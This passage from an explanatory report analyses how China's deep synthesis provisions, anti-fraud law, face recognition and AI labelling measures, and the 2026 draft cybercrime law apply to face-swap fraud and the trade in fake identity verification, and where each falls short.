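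Prosecution statistics can't fill the gap. Prosecutors charged 32,000 people over telecom and online fraud in the same six months, according to China Daily's *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance* (2026). That total should include people who made fraudulent video calls, but probably not a supplier like Xu, who was convicted of infringing personal information.

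## How the deep synthesis rules applied to face-swap fraud

China already had rules on face-swap technology when the Ministry of Public Security announced its 79 cases. The ministry had issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions jointly with the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the industry ministry, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis (深度合成) is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 23 lists face replacement and face manipulation among the techniques, so the rules cover both face swaps in video calls and identity photos animated to blink.

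None of the published accounts of the 79 cases mentions a breach of the Provisions. Cases from before January 2023 couldn't have involved one, and there were probably many of those if the count goes back to 2020. A fraudster who used a face-swap service after the Provisions took effect would have broken Article 6, which bans anyone from using such services for illegal activities. But fraud was already a crime, so the ban gave police little new power. The rest of the Provisions mostly regulate how companies run their services, so they help only when the fraudster uses a service that complies.

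### Who has to comply

The Provisions apply to deep synthesis services offered online within China. Most duties apply to providers, which can be organisations or individuals, and some also apply to the "technical supporters" that help them run their services. Under Article 13, app stores must check that a deep synthesis app has completed its security assessment and official filing, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

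Article 7 requires providers to have a system for preventing telecom and online fraud, but doesn't describe one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Communist Party's long-standing concern about how people create and spread content online first prompted the rules, not fraud. That may be why they suit a fake video posted for the public better than one shown to a single victim or to a bank's computer.

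### Identity checks and consent

Article 9 requires a provider to verify each user's real identity, for instance through a phone or ID number. Articles 10 and 16 also require it to keep logs. If the Jinan fraudster had made the fake relative with a compliant app, police who identified the app could have asked the provider for the user's name.

The phone number is the weak point in an Article 9 check. A fraudster with a SIM card registered using a fake face, like those the Hefei gang's customers wanted, could pass the check under somebody else's name. The record would then lead police to the person whose photo the gang had used.

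Article 10 looks more promising, at least against gangs that work in bulk. It requires providers to review what users upload and what the tool produces, using software or staff. A user who uploads hundreds of identity photos and makes each one blink and nod should be easy to spot. The review would probably miss a fraudster preparing an impersonation call, who might upload only a few pictures of one person, as someone making a joke video would. It might miss bulk users too, because the article requires providers to look for "illegal and harmful information", and a video of a nodding face isn't obviously illegal or harmful.

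Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules requires providers to remind users to inform anyone whose face or voice they edit, and to get that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. The provider doesn't have to check that the user did so, so a fraudster can ignore the reminder, whether the fake face is for a call or an identity check. English-language coverage made the requirement sound stronger than it is. Quartz wrote that companies must get people's consent before making a deepfake of them, and The Diplomat (2023) wrote that the rules prohibit deepfakes made without consent.

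### Assessment and filing

Article 15 requires anyone offering a tool that generates or edits faces or voices to carry out or commission a security assessment. A serious assessment might lead an app to reject identity-card photos or limit how many faces one user can animate. Such restrictions would hinder a gang making 30 videos a day much more than a fraudulent caller who needs one face.

Article 19 also requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms with the regulator. A tool for animating photos in private may not meet that condition. The companies that filed early were unlikely to be supplying fraud gangs. A list published in June 2023 included Meituan's customer service system, Kuaishou's video generator and a Baidu language model, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AI-Deep Synthesis Regulations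 And Legal Challenges* (2023).

The sellers that Qilu Evening News found the same month operated outside this system. The newspaper reported that many face-swap programs had to circulate through private channels, such as social media accounts, because regulators watched the technology closely. That probably kept some casual users away, but the software wasn't expensive. One developer's starter package cost 499 yuan and included video lessons. Another seller offered real-time swapping, which live calls require.

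Such sellers probably count as providers, because the definition includes individuals. If so, they had to carry out the same identity checks and assessments as Baidu and apply the same labels, but the regulator would have had to find them before it could enforce these rules.

### Labels that nobody sees

The Provisions require two kinds of marking. Article 16 requires a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label wherever the content could mislead the public, and lists face-swaps and imitated voices among the content it covers. Article 18 bans anyone from removing or hiding either mark.

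A conspicuous label would ruin an impersonation call. Even in seven seconds, the victim in Jinan might have noticed a label across his relative's face saying that the image was synthetic. Fraudsters would therefore crop the label out or use software that never added one. A ban on removing labels is unlikely to deter someone already planning to steal 300,000 yuan.

Platforms can label the videos people post, and Douyin began requiring such labels in May 2023, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But the Jinan fraudster used a private message and a video call rather than posting a video.

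An automated identity check may have no person to read the label, and a notice in the corner of the picture may make no difference to the software. An invisible mark in the video file's metadata is lost if the gang uses a virtual camera, which passes on the picture without the metadata. A mark hidden in the picture itself might survive, but the verification system would have to look for it, and the Provisions don't require that.

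Enforcement also depends on having a business to act against. Article 21 lets the authorities order a risky service to stop registering users. Article 22 sets no fines and leaves punishment to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. That law has carried higher penalties for a range of violations since January 2026, according to an analysis listed on *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation. These measures give a company with customers and an office a reason to comply. But a gang running open-source software on its own computers doesn't need a provider, and the Jiaozhou gang kept its software on foreign servers.

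### The laws that reach the offenders

About six weeks before the August briefing, Zang Tiewei, a spokesperson for the legislature's legal affairs commission, said that China already had ample laws to deal with face-swap fraud. Zang argued that such fraud was fundamentally no different from older fraud, according to Global Times' *China’s legislature to enhance law enforcement against 'deepfake' scam* (2023). The Criminal Law covered the fraudsters, Zang said, and the anti-fraud law penalized people who gave them technical help.

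The *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), passed by the legislature's standing committee (NPCSC), applies whatever tool the criminals use. Article 25 bans selling personal information to fraudsters, laundering their money or helping them in any other way, and Article 3 extends the law to people abroad who target victims in China or assist those who do. Article 29 requires police handling a fraud to also investigate where the criminals got the personal data. Article 20 provides for the rapid freezing and return of stolen money. That kind of measure saved most of Guo's 4.3 million yuan, which a label on the video couldn't have done once he had paid.

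The law also covers people whose part in a fraud is too small for a criminal conviction. Article 38 allows 10 to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to ten times the illegal gains, according to penalty guidelines from the Chongqing police.

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies at an earlier stage, to anyone who collects, stores, alters or passes on the data. The law firm briefing *China* (Baker McKenzie, 2025) explains that faces count as sensitive information under this law and are subject to stricter requirements. A company that keeps customers' photos from a face check without permission may therefore be breaking the law before any criminal buys them.

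This division makes sense. A victim who loses 300,000 yuan to a fake relative is in the same position whether the fraudster used AI or did a good impression, so there is little reason to write a separate fraud law for each new tool. Companies have to perform duties such as keeping logs, so those duties belong in rules for services.

The anti-fraud law may not cover every case of fake verification, because it defines telecom and online fraud as taking property by deception at a distance. A gang that sells verified accounts to gambling advertisers may not be doing that or helping anyone else do it. Prosecutors can still charge the gang over the personal data involved, though small sellers are harder to prosecute this way.

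### What critics objected to

Much of the foreign criticism was about speech. Hine and Floridi's 2022 comment in Nature Machine Intelligence, *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability, but at what cost?*, warned that the draft rules could reduce online freedom by making platforms more responsible for social stability. Quartz made a similar point about the final rules, suggesting they would mean no more deepfakes of Xi Jinping as Winnie-the-Pooh. AFCEA, an American association for defence and intelligence professionals, published *China’s Deep Fake Law Is Fake*, which objected that the general prohibitions were open to wide interpretation and that Beijing had not applied the law adequately.

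The text of the rules supports the complaint about their breadth. Article 6 bans using deep synthesis to damage "the national image" (国家形象) in the same sentence as violating other people's rights. The national image ban may affect political satire, but it doesn't help against fraud, which would be illegal without it. The duties that could help are narrower, and the most relevant is in Article 7, which requires an anti-fraud system but gives no detail about it.

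In a complaint from Chinese police, 高 and colleagues wrote that China's AI rules left responsibility unclear and lacked the specific standards needed to enforce them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said it was unclear whether a platform that took every required precaution and promptly removed unlawful content could still share civil liability with the user who made the content.

### New rules from 2023 to 2025

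The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023, five days after the ministry's announcement. They made providers responsible for content as its producers and required them to deal with illegal content promptly and report it, according to Dong, Gong and Luo (2023) in *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection*. They also let regulators use technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that break the rules, which partly closes the gap over foreign tools. But the generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they still do not cover a gang using its own copy of a program.

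The face recognition measures, issued by the internet regulator and the police ministry, have applied since 1 June 2025 to companies that scan people's faces. Face data should normally stay on the scanning device, and a company may keep it no longer than necessary. If companies comply, fewer new photos will leak for gangs to animate.

Article 10 of these measures bars companies from making face recognition the only way to verify identity where another method would work as well. The next sentence requires a reasonable alternative for people who refuse a scan, which suggests that the purpose is to give customers a choice. A company could comply by offering either a face scan or a verification code. A thief with a fake face could then still choose the scan, as in the Nanjing case, where Fu could change a victim's password with a face scan alone.

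The measures don't require companies to detect deepfakes. Article 14 lists encryption, access control and intrusion detection, which mainly protect stored data. Baker McKenzie notes that the regulator had softened the rules since its 2023 draft, which would have made companies prioritize other methods over face recognition. That change was meant to avoid burdening business, but it left more face checks for gangs to attack.

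The labelling measures followed on 1 September 2025, together with a compulsory technical standard described in Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). They supply much of the detail that the Provisions left out. A synthetic video must have a visible label on its opening frame and near the player, and a hidden label containing the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Police who obtain an intact file could use the hidden label to find the service, and then the user. The measures also ban both maliciously removing labels and supplying tools to do so.

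The labelling rules contain an exception that a patient fraudster could use. A provider may supply a video without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The exception is convenient for honest film-makers, and the record gives police a lead if the identity on it is real and the victim reports the fraud in time. Live calls and automated face checks present the same difficulty as before.

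### The draft cybercrime law

The police ministry's draft law on preventing cybercrime goes much further. It would require AI providers to detect and block criminal use, report it to the police and keep records. Providers that failed to do so could be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. The draft would also let the internet regulator block foreign services that support cybercrime.

Several clauses closely fit the face-verification trade. Article 12 would ban helping people restore accounts that a platform had lawfully blocked, which is what the three men in Rugao did for WeChat thieves. It would also ban holding large numbers of accounts registered by others without good reason, which fairly describes the Jiaozhou gang's stock. Someone who earned less than 20,000 yuan this way could be fined up to 200,000 yuan without a criminal conviction. That would solve much of the problem of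 small suppliers, whose earnings may fall below the threshold for the personal-data offence.

In its explanation of the draft, the ministry says that police often struggle to deal with the gangs that supply cybercriminals because there is no clear legal basis. Zang's assurance in 2023 that the law was ample was about fraud and direct help with it, while the ministry means the wider trade in accounts, tools and services.

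Article 41 of the draft might apply to live video calls. It would require smartphone makers and online services to detect AI-generated content and either remove it or add a label if it has none. A phone that did this during a call could warn the victim before they sent any money. However, the draft doesn't mention calls, and the phone would have to recognise the fake within seconds.

Article 16 could make matters worse. It would require services to recheck users' identities when an account behaves unusually, and more often in places and periods with a lot of cybercrime. If companies do this with face scans, gangs will have more checks that they can charge customers to bypass.

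The draft has also drawn objections about surveillance, censorship and its reach beyond China, according to a summary on NPC Observer's page *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*. One reason is Article 51, which would require network operators to give police and state security agencies technical access and help with decryption.

None of this is law yet. The ministry published the draft on 31 January 2026 and took comments until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). The law had been on the legislature's reserve list every year from 2021 to 2025, but the 2026 legislative plan, as revised in April, doesn't name it among the bills for review or preparation. In July the ministry told reporters it was still pushing the law forward, Beijing News reported. Without a place in the 2026 plan, the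 law is unlikely to pass soon.
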